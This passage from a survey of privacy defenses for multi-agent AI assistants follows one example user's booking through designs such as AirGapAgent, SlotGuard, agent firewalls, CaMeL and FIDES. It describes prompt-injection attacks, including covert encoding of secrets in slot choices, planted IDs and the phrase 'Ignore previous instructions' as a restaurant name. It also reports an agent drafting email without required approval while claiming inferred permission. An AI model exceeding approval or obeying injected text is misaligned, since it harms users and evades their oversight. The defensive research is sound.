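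The trained instructor still failed to protect about a fifth of the private items under a new attack. Wen and colleagues used a different test from AirGapAgent's, so the two sets of percentages aren't comparable. An attacker who fools AirGapAgent's conversational model gets only the fields the minimiser selected, but one who fools a supervised agent can ask for anything in Maya's history. The two approaches also combine well, since an instructor could advise a task agent that holds only selected data.

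### Whether less context means worse work

One objection to withholding context is that agents need it to do good work. Without it, Maya's task agent has to ask whether cured salmon is safe for her.

*AORCHESTRA* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a small experiment on how much context to give another agent. In the system it describes, an orchestrator splits a job into parts and creates a new agent for each, with an instruction, some context, a set of tools and a model. The researchers varied only the context, on 50 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of practical questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. Agents received either no context beyond their instruction, all of the orchestrator's context, or a selection the orchestrator considered relevant.

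The paper gives average scores of 86% with no context, 84% with full context and 96% with selected context. These averages don't match its results by difficulty level, which fit 42, 42 and 46 tasks solved out of 50, or 84%, 84% and 92%. In both sets of figures, full context was no better than none, and selected context was best. Ruan and colleagues explain that agents without context lacked clues from earlier steps, while full context distracted agents with irrelevant material. A lead of four tasks out of 50 could partly be luck, but the experiment doesn't support the idea that an agent works best when it can see everything.

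The GAIA results don't show how well a selection protects privacy, because the tasks had no private history to protect and nobody measured leaks. The orchestrator saw everything and chose what to pass on by relevance rather than permission. Maya's treatment schedule is highly relevant to choosing a date, so an orchestrator using that test might well pass it on. Even an agent with "no context" received an instruction written by a model that had read everything, and that instruction could contain a private detail.

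AirGapAgent shows that selecting by permission makes agents less useful. Part of that loss comes from withholding a fact altogether when a less revealing version would do. "Not Thursday the 14th" and "free on Tuesday, Wednesday or Friday" are equally useful to a task agent, but the second reveals less, and a restricted message format can make the history agent send it.

### Letting the user set the rules

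Each of these designs needs a source of norms. AirGapAgent relies on a one-sentence directive and the model's judgment of what is customary, which can be odd. For example, Gemini Ultra labelled holiday preferences as appropriate to reveal in a job interview, reasoning that an employer needs certainty when scheduling shifts. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) describes a dispute over whether researchers should revise, supplement or replace contextual integrity for agents. One instruction may set off actions across several services, and the relevant settings and norms can be hard to identify in advance.

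Maya could supply the norms herself. With a standing permission, she decides once for all similar cases, such as always letting her assistant tell a restaurant about raw food. With per-request approval, the assistant asks each time. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed systems for letting users set such rules, then tried out five commercial agents in May and June 2026.

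The products relied heavily on per-request approval. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked before every action covered by a permission setting, and the researchers found no way to approve any in advance. Its agent mode, which controls a remote browser, had no such settings and opened Gmail without asking. Claude let users set each permission to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". But under "Needs approval", it once created an email draft without asking, and technical data in the browser showed that the request was tagged as not requiring approval. Claude said it had inferred permission from the user's prompt. To prevent this reliably, a user would have to block the tool entirely.

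Withdrawing a permission can be harder than granting it. Michael and Roesner found no way within Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, to withdraw a session's access to a folder. A new session started without the access, but reopening the old one brought it back. Only six of the 21 research proposals clearly let users change or revoke a permission later. AirGapAgent, by contrast, adds any extra disclosure Maya approves to her directive and gives her no way to take it back.

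Sharing private information can do more than embarrass a user. Michael and Roesner cite a September 2026 report in *The Guardian* that Meta's assistant Muse gave out a user's home address without permission, sending a buyer to his house.

Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems*, propose a broader set of controls, in five groups:

- presence: whether an agent may be there at all, or run in the background;
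- collection: what it may gather, including traces such as text the user typed and deleted;
- later use: whether anyone may use the data for advertising or training, share it further or have staff read it;
- persistence: whether the agent may stay active after the task;
- autonomy: which decisions it may make without asking.

By default, an agent would use only the data that the user's task requires, and the user would have to explicitly allow anything more. This makes the task a kind of permission. When Maya asks for a dinner booking, she agrees only to the use of her free dates for that purpose.

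Eight prototypes were built to show that this is technically possible. In one, a user books a weekend trip and decides for each type of action whether the agent may go ahead or must ask. If the user has set no rule for an action, the agent must ask, and it declines to act if the user doesn't answer. Without these preferences, the agent took four of the six actions in the example without approval. In another prototype, the user's preferences travel with every message, so each later agent receives them along with the data.

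A recipient can ignore a preference. When the prototype's agent sent queries to eight publishers, the ones that honoured the preference stopped logging, but the model provider's log stayed much the same. Maya can check whether an agent running on her laptop has kept her data, but she has to trust the company if the agent runs in its cloud. Kochar and colleagues reviewed the documentation of 30 existing products in October 2026 and found that only 40% of the settings and actions had a documented default. Six products let users opt out of having company staff review their data.

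### Consent fatigue

More controls mean more prompts, and people tire of answering them. Michael and Roesner point to earlier research in which users who faced too many prompts ignored warnings or granted more access than they needed to. Many web users now click "accept" on cookie banners out of habit. Under IsolateGPT, Maya's dinner could require five approvals, and she may have stopped reading them by the fourth. Each unnecessary prompt makes a careless approval more likely, which helps an attacker who needs only one.

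Some products ask users fewer questions by letting a language model approve actions. This brings back the problem that approval was meant to solve, because someone may be able to manipulate the model, and the user often can't see how it decides. Of the 21 proposals Michael and Roesner examined, none combined little work for the user, precisely defined rules and enforcement by ordinary software.

Contextual integrity suggests that an assistant can ask less often if it follows rules about information flows and asks only about flows that no rule covers. Maya might need only three rules to start with. Her assistant may share her free evenings with people she is meeting, tell restaurants what she can't eat but not why, and discuss treatment only with her clinic. A settings page or a permission database could hold these rules, and she would see a question only when, say, a restaurant asked for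 her date of birth. The question should name the recipient, the exact information and the purpose, because she can't judge a request as vague as "Allow access to profile?"

How well people would manage with rules like these is still an open question. Kochar and colleagues built prototypes that show software can carry and apply preferences, but they did not test the prototypes on users and list such studies as future work.

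### Legal duties to minimise data

The law places some of this burden on the companies. Article 25 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, requires data protection "by design and by default". An organisation that decides why and how to process personal data must build principles such as data minimisation into its systems, taking account of the cost, the risks and the state of the art. Its default settings must limit processing to the data necessary for each specific purpose. This limit applies to how much data it collects, how extensively it processes them, how long it keeps them and who can access them.

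The article does not require anyone to split an assistant in two, and a great deal depends on how a company describes its purpose. A company that says its purpose is to book a dinner would struggle to explain why Maya's treatment records are in the context window, but one that says its purpose is to provide a personal assistant can argue that nearly everything is necessary. Kochar and colleagues complain that companies tend to choose broad purposes such as "improving services", and want the law to measure necessity against the task the user requested. A design like AirGapAgent would make that standard practical to check because it lists the fields each task received.

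In the United States, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) has a "minimum necessary" standard. Healthcare providers, health insurers and contractors that handle records for them must make reasonable efforts to use, disclose or request only the health information that the purpose requires. They must also apply a need-to-know rule to their staff by identifying who needs which kinds of information. Exceptions to the standard include disclosures to a provider for treatment, disclosures to the patient and disclosures that the patient has authorised in writing.

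HIPAA protects Maya's information much better on the clinic's side of the conversation than on her own. If the clinic runs a booking agent, it should give that agent appointment times but not her diagnosis. But if she has her records sent to a consumer assistant, HIPAA generally doesn't cover the assistant's copy unless the company behind it is working on the clinic's behalf. Without that coverage, the minimum necessary standard wouldn't stop her assistant from loading the whole file to book a restaurant table.

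## Sending typed answers and references instead of text

Once the history agent has worked out that the colleague is allowed to know Maya's free evenings, it might write "Thursdays are hard for her this month, but Tuesday works", which contains no medical word but still hints at a pattern. A gate that screens free text has to recognise every wording that reveals private information. A filter for manipulative incoming messages likewise has to anticipate every phrasing, and a dishonest restaurant needs only one that the filter misses. If the agents may exchange only choices from a fixed list, such as one of 32 dinner slots, the gate can check each message with a few lines of ordinary code.

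### How much an answer can carry

A reply chosen from *k* options carries at most log₂(*k*) bits of information, since about that many yes-or-no questions are enough to identify it. A reply that picks one of 32 dinner slots carries at most 5 bits, and 20 such replies carry at most 100. A 200-character message can carry about 950 bits, even if it uses only lower-case letters and spaces.

A hundred bits is still a lot, since about 33 are enough to single out one person on Earth (2³³ is roughly 8.6 billion, slightly more than the world's population). Honest answers about dinner slots wouldn't identify anyone, because they only describe Maya's evenings. But a malicious calendar invitation could take over the history agent and make it use the slots as a code. With 32 slots, each letter of the alphabet can have its own, so twelve replies could spell "chemotherapy". The gate can make this much harder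 by limiting the number of replies and checking each one against the calendar. If only four of the 32 slots are free, a reply that passes the check carries at most 2 bits.

The calculation measures how much information an answer contains, not how sensitive it is. A yes-or-no answer to "Is Maya having medical treatment?" is a single bit, but it is private, so someone still has to decide which questions the history agent may answer.

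### Typed answers in a scheduling agent

In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) built three systems in which a quarantined agent reads untrusted material and a privileged agent takes the actions. The quarantined agent may pass only four types of data to the privileged agent: whole numbers, decimal numbers, true-or-false values, and choices from a list the designer wrote in advance. None of these can hold an instruction such as "send me the calendar".

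One of the three systems does nearly the same job as Maya's assistant. The quarantined agent reads the other person's emails and lists the proposed times, choosing each from a fixed set of slots. The privileged agent compares the list with the user's calendar, then either proposes other times or adds the meeting. A separate agent writes the reply. In Maya's case, the task agent would read the colleague's emails and the history agent would compare the times.

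The researchers planted a marker word in every calendar entry and had a malicious correspondent try to extract it. Attack success fell to zero, as it did in their shopping and bug-fixing systems. But the calendar test checks only for the marker word, so it would miss anything the correspondent could infer from the times offered.

Jacob and colleagues chose these types to keep instructions out, and keeping secrets in is a stricter requirement. A 64-bit whole number can't give an order, but it can encode nearly twice as many bits as it takes to identify a person. To protect Maya's history, numbers need narrow ranges and lists need a maximum length. (The researchers do cap list lengths, to stop attackers from encoding text in them.)

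Fixed types also lose nuance. The shopping system reduces each customer review to two scores from 0 to 10, for how strongly it supports the product and how relevant it is. The agent that buys the product can tell that reviewers disliked a pair of shoes but not that the shoes run small. *Twin Agent* (2026) describes this as a general difficulty, because the quarantined agent has to compress everything it reads into the little that the other agent needs for its next decision. If Maya's format has only a "cooked dishes" option, it can't convey whether cured salmon is safe. The designer can add options for cured fish, soft cheese and runny eggs, but has to anticipate each one, and a very specific combination of options starts to describe a medical diet.

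### Placeholders that trusted code fills in

Sometimes an agent has to pass on a value that it never needs to read. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed giving such values names and letting ordinary software, which he calls the controller, handle the contents. If a user asks for a summary of the latest email, the steps are:

1. The privileged model, which takes the user's requests and can use tools, asks the controller to fetch the email and store it as `$VAR1`.
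2. The controller does so without showing the model the text.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller inserts the email and sends it to a quarantined model that has no tools.
4. The controller stores the summary as `$VAR2` and tells the privileged model only that it is ready.
5. The privileged model asks the controller to display `$VAR2` to the user.

A prompt injection in the email reaches only the quarantined model, which can't act on it. Willison lets the controller pass on that model's answers only if it can first check that they belong to a fixed set of categories.

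He wanted to keep strangers' text away from the model with the tools, but the same mechanism can keep Maya's details away from her task agent. When the restaurant's form has a field for a phone number, the task agent enters `$MAYA_PHONE`, and trusted code substitutes the number when submitting the form. The number never enters the task agent's context window, so no text on a web page can make the agent repeat it.

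A page might still get the agent to put the placeholder into the wrong form, so the code that fills in the value has to check the destination and release Maya's number only to the restaurant she chose. Placeholders can also hide a bad value from the privileged model. If the quarantined model looks up the colleague's address in an email thread, a hidden instruction could make it return an attacker's address, and the privileged model would send the invitation there because it can't see the address. Willison later credited CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system that checks where data may go at each step, with fixing a flaw in his pattern.

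Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and its protection fails if one programming mistake lets untrusted text through. Attackers can also trick the user. For example, a malicious email could make the quarantined model display a block of encoded private text and ask the user to paste it into a website.

### Hiding local values from the model's provider

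If Maya's assistant runs on her laptop but uses a large model in the cloud, everything in the context window goes to the model's provider. An early solution was to have a small local model query the stronger remote model on the user's behalf. In *PAPILLON* (Li, Raghuram and colleagues, 2024), the local model rewrites the user's request without the personal details, sends it off, and combines the reply with the original request.

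They tested it on 237 real requests people had sent to ChatGPT. With Llama 3.1 8B as the local model and GPT-4o-mini as the remote one, the system matched the quality of the original answer 85.5% of the time, and 7.5% of the private details reached the provider. Blanking out those details prevented any leaks, but lowered the quality figure to 77.2%. The local model working alone reached 81.5%, also without leaks, so the remote model added only four percentage points.

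PAPILLON's local model writes free text, which makes its mistakes hard to predict. It sometimes removed facts that the remote model needed, and in one case it wrote a prompt about cheap transport when the user wanted an email rewritten. The leakage figure is based on a language model's judgments, which human raters agreed with 86% of the time.

SlotGuard, a more recent system, leaves most of the text alone and replaces only the sensitive values. Xia and Park (2026), in *SlotGuard*, describe a session log in which an agent ran a debugging command that listed the programs on the machine. One line of the output contained a secret access key for a cloud service. The user had never typed the key into the chat, but the agent added the output to its transcript, which it sends to the provider again on every later turn. With SlotGuard in between, the transcript takes this route:

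1. The output arrives on the user's machine. SlotGuard's rules spot the key from its place in the command. Other rules look for file paths, email addresses and the names of internal machines.
2. SlotGuard replaces the key with a random fake in the same format and records the pair in a local table, so that later occurrences get the same fake.
3. It replaces the private parts of a path with typed labels. Xia and Park's example turns `/Users/alice/acme/legal/layoff_bob.pdf` into `[REPO_ROOT_1]/legal/[SENSITIVE_DOC_1].pdf`.
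4. The provider's model reads the altered transcript and writes the next command with the fake key and the labels in it.
5. SlotGuard checks these against its table, puts the real values back and lets the command run locally. The real values don't go back into the transcript.

Each label corresponds to an identifier, HMAC*ₖ*(type ∥ value), which is a checksum of the value and its type computed with a secret key *k*. The same value gets the same identifier throughout a session. Each session uses a new key, so the provider cannot match identifiers between sessions.

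Fakes and labels that keep their original shape make a large difference to the agent's work. The table shows success on 200 test tasks:

| Model | SlotGuard | Typed placeholders | Original transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 100.0% | 21.5% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.0% | 20.5% | 100.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.5% | 31.5% | 93.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 89.5% | 38.5% | 100.0% |

Generic redaction, which replaces each value with an uninformative label, cut the success rate to 2.5% for all four models, because a model can't write a working command when a value it needs is missing. The typed placeholders in the comparison name the kind of value but don't preserve its form, so the placeholder for a path doesn't look like a path.

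SlotGuard removed all 20,814 sensitive characters from 9,229 test paths and hid all 852 planted credentials. Typed placeholders let through the 23.5% of credentials that were split into pieces in the transcript. SlotGuard catches these by recording which fragments belong together.

These perfect scores are for values that the researchers planted and marked. On a separate set of 30 filenames, the rules alone found only 40% of the sensitive ones. An optional local model found them all but takes about 0.7 seconds, compared with 14 microseconds for the rules.

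The labels also reveal some information. In the example, the provider still learns that the user has a sensitive PDF in a legal folder. On Maya's laptop, a folder called "oncology" would reveal more than the name of any file in it, unless SlotGuard recognised the folder name as private. A more generic label would hide this, but the results for generic redaction show how much that can reduce usefulness. Xia and Park did not test whether a capable attacker could work out the hidden values from what remains, and they warn that SlotGuard can't stop a prompt injection from sending data out.

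### Restricting messages in both directions

*Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2025) combines typed messages with less precise personal data. Its design puts one firewall between the assistant and the user's records and another between the assistant and the outside party.

The first firewall is a language model that rewrites records before the assistant reads them, following rules for the type of task. For a travel booking, it turns "medical checkups scheduled June 10 and 12" into "Not available June 10 and 12", reduces a Paris street address to "Paris area", and blocks passport details altogether. AirGapAgent can only pass on a whole field or withhold it. This firewall receives neither the outside party's messages nor the assistant's queries, so a restaurant can't try to persuade it to release more. For one dinner, "not available on Thursday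 the 14th" would hide Maya's reason well enough, but six months of unavailable dates would reveal the pattern of her treatment, so the rule also has to limit the period.

The second firewall turns incoming messages into a fixed set of fields. Suppose the restaurant writes that it has a table on Tuesday at 7:30 for about €45 a head, that tables are going fast, and that for safety reasons it needs a list of the guest's medical appointments.

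1. A language model extracts the contents into named fields, such as time and price.
2. An ordinary program deletes any field that isn't in the format and any value of the wrong type. The format has fields for a time, a price and a question about dietary needs, but none for medical appointments or urgency, so those parts of the message disappear.
3. The program replaces names with labels such as "restaurant_1". A restaurant called "Ignore previous instructions" therefore can't smuggle in a command. The real name returns when the assistant's reply goes out.

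A prompt injection may well fool the model in the first step, but the design doesn't rely on that model, because only what the program accepts can reach the assistant.

Another language model wrote the rules and formats from sample conversations. Depending on the domain, the formats have 112 to 217 fields, which a designer would otherwise have to specify by hand.

The researchers tested the design with 864 attacks from ConVerse, a benchmark in which an outside agent helps with a travel, property or insurance task while also pursuing a hidden aim. Privacy attacks try to extract personal details. Security attacks try to manipulate the assistant, for example into exceeding the user's budget. Coverage is the share of the task's required parts in the final plan, measured here during the privacy attacks:

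| Model | Privacy attacks that succeeded, without → with firewalls | Security attacks that succeeded, without → with | Coverage, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84.7% → 10.2% | 60.4% → 3.4% | 96.6% → 91.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.9% → 16.8% | 10.7% → 4.2% | 96.3% → 99.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.9% → 10.2% | 23.9% → 1.0% | 82.8% → 92.9% |

A GPT-5 judge also rated the plans slightly higher with the firewalls than without. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest that the assistant works better when there is less irrelevant material to distract it. But GPT-5's coverage fell by five points with the firewalls.

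In travel planning tests with GPT-5, 88.5% of privacy attacks succeeded without either firewall. Rewriting the user's data alone reduced this to 29.3%. Surprisingly, converting the incoming messages alone reduced it more, to 20.7%. An assistant apparently gives away much less private data if it never receives a persuasive request for it. Using both firewalls reduced the success rate to 7.8%.

Abdelnabi and colleagues also tested an adaptation of AirGapAgent, which let through 67.3% of privacy attacks, compared with 5.5% for the two firewalls. The comparison disadvantages AirGapAgent because it does badly with broad tasks, and the task here covered a whole trip, including restaurants, activities and insurance.

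Most of the remaining privacy failures came from overly specific details, such as "rock climbing and scuba diving" when "high-risk adventure activities" would have been enough. Others came from free text inside a permitted field. One rule allowed "recent claim history" for an insurance quote, but the stored record included descriptions of specific equipment and amounts, which were shared too. Maya's format could fail the same way if it had a "special requests" field. The history agent might write "no raw fish, immune system weak after treatment", and a program that checks only whether the field contains text would accept it.

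About three quarters of the remaining security failures were offers that fitted the format but served the seller, mostly in insurance. The format can't exclude a real product that the user doesn't need, or a false price. Abdelnabi and colleagues acknowledge that removing the sales talk may even remove clues that would make an assistant suspicious. Like Bagdasaryan and colleagues, they assume that nobody has tampered with the user's own records.

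### Limiting what happens to an answer afterwards

A well-chosen answer can still end up in the wrong place later. The task agent might save Maya's free evenings in a shared memory, write them to a log or forward them to another tool. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *MNC*, short for Minimum-Necessary Communication, treat each answer as a declassification, meaning a deliberate, approved release of something derived from private data. They attach a contract to it:

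*c* = (*p*, *r*, *F*, *ℓ*, *φ*, *μ*)

The contract's six parts are the purpose, the recipient, the permitted fields, the lifetime, where the answer may go next, and whether anyone may store it in memory. For Maya, the contract might allow the task agent to receive one dinner slot, use it during the current turn to write to the colleague, and store nothing. A program called a reference monitor checks every message, tool call, log entry and memory access against the contract. Anything derived from the answer inherits the contract, and agents can make its terms stricter but never looser.

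The system chooses the content of the answer from a list of candidates defined by the application's developer. For a meeting, these might be a full explanation of the user's availability, a redacted summary, a statement that a certain time is feasible, or a single slot. The system discards candidates that break the contract or don't give the recipient enough to do its job, then picks the one with the lowest estimated risk. "Minimum" means the least revealing option on the developer's list, and there may be a better option that the developer didn't think of.

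To measure what leaks inside the system, Xu and colleagues ask how much an attacker gains from reading the internal messages, tool calls, logs and memory. They call this excess inference leakage:

Δ = Acc(*g*(*Y*, *T*, *Z*) = *S*) − Acc(*g*(*Y*, *Z*) = *S*)

Here *S* is the secret, *g* is the attacker's method of guessing it, *Y* is the public result, *Z* is public background and *T* is the record of internal activity. Acc is the share of correct guesses. If an attacker could correctly guess the reason for Maya's absences 30% of the time from the booking alone, and 70% of the time from the booking and the logs together, the excess would be 40 percentage points. The measure excludes what the booking itself reveals.

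The main experiment used 200 scenarios from MAGPIE, a benchmark in which several agents with private information must coordinate. The researchers ran each scenario on three small open models and took the most successful of five automated attackers. In a separate test, they gave the agents answers with identical wording and counted how often the system allowed forbidden forwarding, logging, storage or late retrieval.

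| Arrangement | Task success | Excess leakage (points) | Forbidden reuse allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents share everything | 37.3% | 32.6 | 97.6% |
| Rewritten text, no contract | 32.5% | 6.3 | 99.9% |
| Minimal answer only, no contract | 52.8% | 3.5 | 95.4% |
| Reference monitor alone | 40.2% | 24.6 | 0.8% |
| MNC | 56.7% | 3.5 | 0.4% |
| MNC with a limit on total risk | 47.3% | 2.6 | 0.4% |
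| The same, with delegation | 37.8% | 1.7 | 0.3% |

A minimal answer without a contract leaked no more than MNC did, so restricting the form of the answer accounts for nearly all the reduction in leakage. In the reuse test, where every arrangement passed on the same short answer, the monitor alone blocked almost all forbidden reuse. A developer who can build only one of the two can therefore choose between reducing leakage and reducing forbidden reuse. The limit on total risk also includes what earlier answers revealed.

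The leakage figures depend on the attackers used, and better attackers might extract more. The models had seven or eight billion parameters and are weak by current standards, which may explain why even the best arrangement failed at over 40% of the tasks.

Xu and colleagues also built 400 cases that require evidence derived from private data, where a bare receipt isn't always enough. Sharing everything solved 86.5% of them but exposed forbidden information in 58.4%. MNC cut exposure to 4.2%, but success fell to 68.4%. When the system could also delegate the private part of the work to a trusted component that returned only the result, success rose to 80.4% and exposure fell to 1.6%. In Maya's case, the history agent could read the menu and answer "suitable" or "unsuitable", so the task agent would never need her dietary rules. However, the menu is a stranger's text, so having the history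 agent read it brings back the risk of prompt injection.

### Notion's release judge

Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, has applied similar ideas to agents that work with private data. The evidence so far is thin. The abstract of *Breaking the Lethal Trifecta*, a USENIX talk by Notion's chief information security officer, Tsao, describes a Causal Isolation Architecture that divides untrusted instructions, private data and outside communication between isolated components. Only "typed abstractions" pass between the components, and a "rule-of-two release judge" determines how much to release based on how trusted the requester is and how sensitive the source is. The judge is meant to remove exact facts but keep useful guidance based on them.

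The abstract reports 0.0% observed leakage and 83% to 100% usefulness with OpenAI and Anthropic models, while comparable single agents leaked private facts. It doesn't give the number of tests, describe the attacks, define usefulness or explain which results counted as "claim-eligible". The number of tests matters because if 20 independent tests produce no leaks, the true leakage rate could still be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level, while 300 tests without a leak would lower that limit to about 1%.

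Tsao also leaves open whether the judge is a language model. If it is, someone may be able to mislead it. Even a judge that wrongly releases something only 1% of the time has an 18% chance of doing so at least once in 20 independent decisions. How much a mistake reveals about Maya depends on the format. A judge that approves free text could release her whole treatment schedule at once, while one that can approve only a dinner slot can release at most 5 bits per decision.

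## Labels that follow private data through the system

Once a dinner slot has passed the gate, a program that sees only the words "Tuesday at 7:30" can't tell whether the slot came from a calendar full of medical appointments or from the restaurant. Information flow control attaches a label to each piece of data, carries the label over to anything derived from that data, and checks the label before the data goes anywhere. MNC's contracts, which also pass to anything derived from an answer, are a recent variation on this much older idea.

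### Labels, joins and the flow rule

The computer scientist Dorothy Denning gave the method its standard form in 1976, in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*. A lattice here is a set of labels with an order between them, written ⊑, which means "is no more restrictive than". The simplest has two labels, L for public data and H for secret data, with L ⊑ H. The join of two labels, written ⊔, is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both, so L ⊔ H = H. The system then follows two rules:

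- Data derived from *x* and *y* gets the label ℓ(*x*) ⊔ ℓ(*y*).
- Data with the label ℓ may flow to a destination with clearance *d* only if ℓ ⊑ *d*.

Two levels are too crude for Maya, because the restaurant and the colleague need different facts. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) also describes labels that list who may read the data. The join is the overlap of the lists. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a summary of both. A message may go out only if every recipient is on its list.

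A separate integrity label records whether the data comes from a trusted source. Anything derived from both trusted and untrusted data is untrusted. A malicious calendar invitation is private and untrusted, so it needs both kinds of label.

### Noninterference and why Maya's assistant has to break it

In 1982, Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined a stricter goal called noninterference, under which secret data has no effect at all on what an uncleared observer sees. Let *h*₁ and *h*₂ be two versions of Maya's history that differ only in private facts, and let *V*(*h*) be everything the task agent observes when the history is *h*. Noninterference requires

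*V*(*h*₁) = *V*(*h*₂).

Suppose the clinic moves Maya's treatment from Thursday to Tuesday. A useful assistant must stop offering Tuesday, so the task agent sees a different list of dates, and the equation fails. An assistant that satisfied the equation would have to offer the same dates whatever was on her calendar, even if she had treatment on one of them.

Declassification makes a deliberate exception. If *r*(*h*) is the answer that Maya has agreed to release, such as her free evenings this week, a weaker condition can still hold:

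if *r*(*h*₁) = *r*(*h*₂), then *V*(*h*₁) = *V*(*h*₂).

Two histories that leave the same evenings free must look the same to the task agent, even if Maya spends her Thursdays at a clinic in one and at choir practice in the other. This condition doesn't limit how much *r* itself reveals, so someone still has to choose *r* well. *Agent libOS* (2026) cites earlier work that classifies releases by what is released, who may release it, where and when. In *Agent libOS*, each approval can be used only once, to send one exact message to one recipient.

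A language model can produce different wording on different runs from the same history, so *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) uses a probabilistic version of noninterference. Under this version, private facts must not change the probability of anything an outsider sees, apart from what the outsider could learn from whether the program finishes.

### Maya's booking, label by label

The table follows the labels from the calendar to the restaurant. The history agent may read everything, so the lists leave it out.

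| Data | Who may read it | Where the label comes from |
|---|---|---|
| "Treatment, Thursday the 14th" | Maya, clinic | Set when the entry arrives |
| Free evenings, as the history agent works them out | Maya | Join of the treatment entry with a work meeting that only Maya and her employer may read |
| The same evenings after release | Maya, task agent, colleague | Declassification under Maya's rule for people she is meeting |
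| "Tuesday", which the colleague picks | Maya, task agent, colleague | Join of the released evenings and the colleague's reply |
| "Tuesday" after a second release | Maya, task agent, colleague, restaurant | Declassification when Maya confirms the plan |
| "No raw food" after release | Maya, task agent, restaurant | Declassification under her rule for restaurants |
| Booking request with the date and the diet | Maya, task agent, restaurant | Join of the two rows above |

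Before the release, only Maya may read the list of free evenings, because the history agent derived it from the treatment entry, even though the list contains no medical words. At the end, the task agent may send the booking request to the restaurant, but it may not copy in the colleague, who isn't cleared to see the dietary information.

### Label creep

Once a model has read the treatment entry, the entry can influence anything the model writes. The safe assumption is that everything it writes from then on, even a greeting, is as private as the entry. Labels only become more restrictive as the work goes on, a problem known as label creep, and eventually the assistant can't send anything to anyone.

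Dividing the work between agents slows the spread of sensitive labels. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated over 9,000 tasks, each with 4 to 20 interdependent tool calls, and counted how many calls involved a sensitive label. Labels spread most in a layout with a central orchestrator, because an agent that passed on a sensitive result also picked up its label. With five working agents and four sensitive calls, this layout added about five percentage points to the unavoidable spread. Letting every agent talk directly to every other added nothing, but that layout has 10 links to monitor with five agents and 190 with twenty.

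Giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents reduced the spread in every layout, which supports keeping Maya's mail and calendar with one history agent. No layout stopped the spread completely, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that declassification is still necessary. Their simulation contained no language models, and it counted every call with a sensitive label as a loss, although a real system would allow some of those calls.

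Another remedy is to track influence more precisely. Costa and colleagues cite a method that identifies which messages influenced a model's reply, then regenerates the reply from those messages alone, so the reply needs only their labels. A designer can also keep private or untrusted text out of the main model's context window, as Willison proposed doing with placeholders. CaMeL and FIDES, both from 2025, combine this approach with labels.

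### CaMeL and FIDES

The harness carries out the model's tool calls, so ordinary code in the harness can first check the labels against a policy and block a call, even when the model's reasoning strongly favors the call.

Like ACE, CaMeL makes the model commit to a plan in advance. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works, which for Maya would go like this:

1. A privileged model reads her request and writes a short program in restricted Python: fetch the colleague's email, extract the proposed evening, compare it with the calendar, reply.
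2. An interpreter, which is conventional software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. As in Willison's pattern, a quarantined model extracts the evening from the email, and the interpreter stores it out of the privileged model's sight.
4. Every stored value has tags for where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written in Python receives the call, its arguments and their tags, and allows or denies it.

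A hidden instruction in the email can't add a step to the program. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the prompt injections in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks.

But the instruction can still change a value. In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a homeowner ask a CaMeL agent to let in his daughter, whose ID was in a recent message. Text planted in the message substituted the attacker's ID, and the agent gave the attacker access to the front door. CaMeL records where an ID came from, but a policy has to use that record to block the attack. *CaMeLoT* adds a check of the whole program before any tool runs. For example, it could reject a plan that books the table before Maya confirms.

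FIDES, from Microsoft, lets the model plan as it goes. The model's context window has its own label. When a tool returns something with a stricter label, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can open the variable, but the context window then takes on the stricter label, which limits what the model can do afterwards. The model can also ask an isolated model a question and receive a typed answer. The answer's label also records its type, so a policy can accept a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted email but reject free text from it.

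Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. An ordinary agent without checks fell for 152 attacks, and FIDES with its policy checks switched off fell for 21. With the checks on, both fell for none, so the security came from the checks. Hiding text in variables mainly preserved the agent's usefulness, as the share of tasks completed without an attack shows:

| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
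|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The middle column shows the effect of label creep. After the ordinary agent reads an untrusted message, the checks block most of what it tries next. Travel is the exception because the policies let many travel tools run even after the agent has read untrusted text. OpenAI's o1 handled the variables better than GPT-4o, and newer models should do better still.

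These tests measured protection against hijacking more than protection of Maya's secrets, because FIDES hid data only because it was untrusted, never because it was confidential. Its formal guarantee, explicit secrecy, is also weaker than noninterference. It covers data that the agent copies into a message, but not what an observer can infer from which tools the agent uses. If Maya's assistant calls a taxi firm only on treatment days, the firm can learn the pattern from the bookings. Costa and colleagues accept this because noninterference would rule out nearly every public action after the agent had read something private. *The LLMbda Calculus* objects that leaks through an agent's choices can be efficient, so an attacker might extract a lot of information this way.

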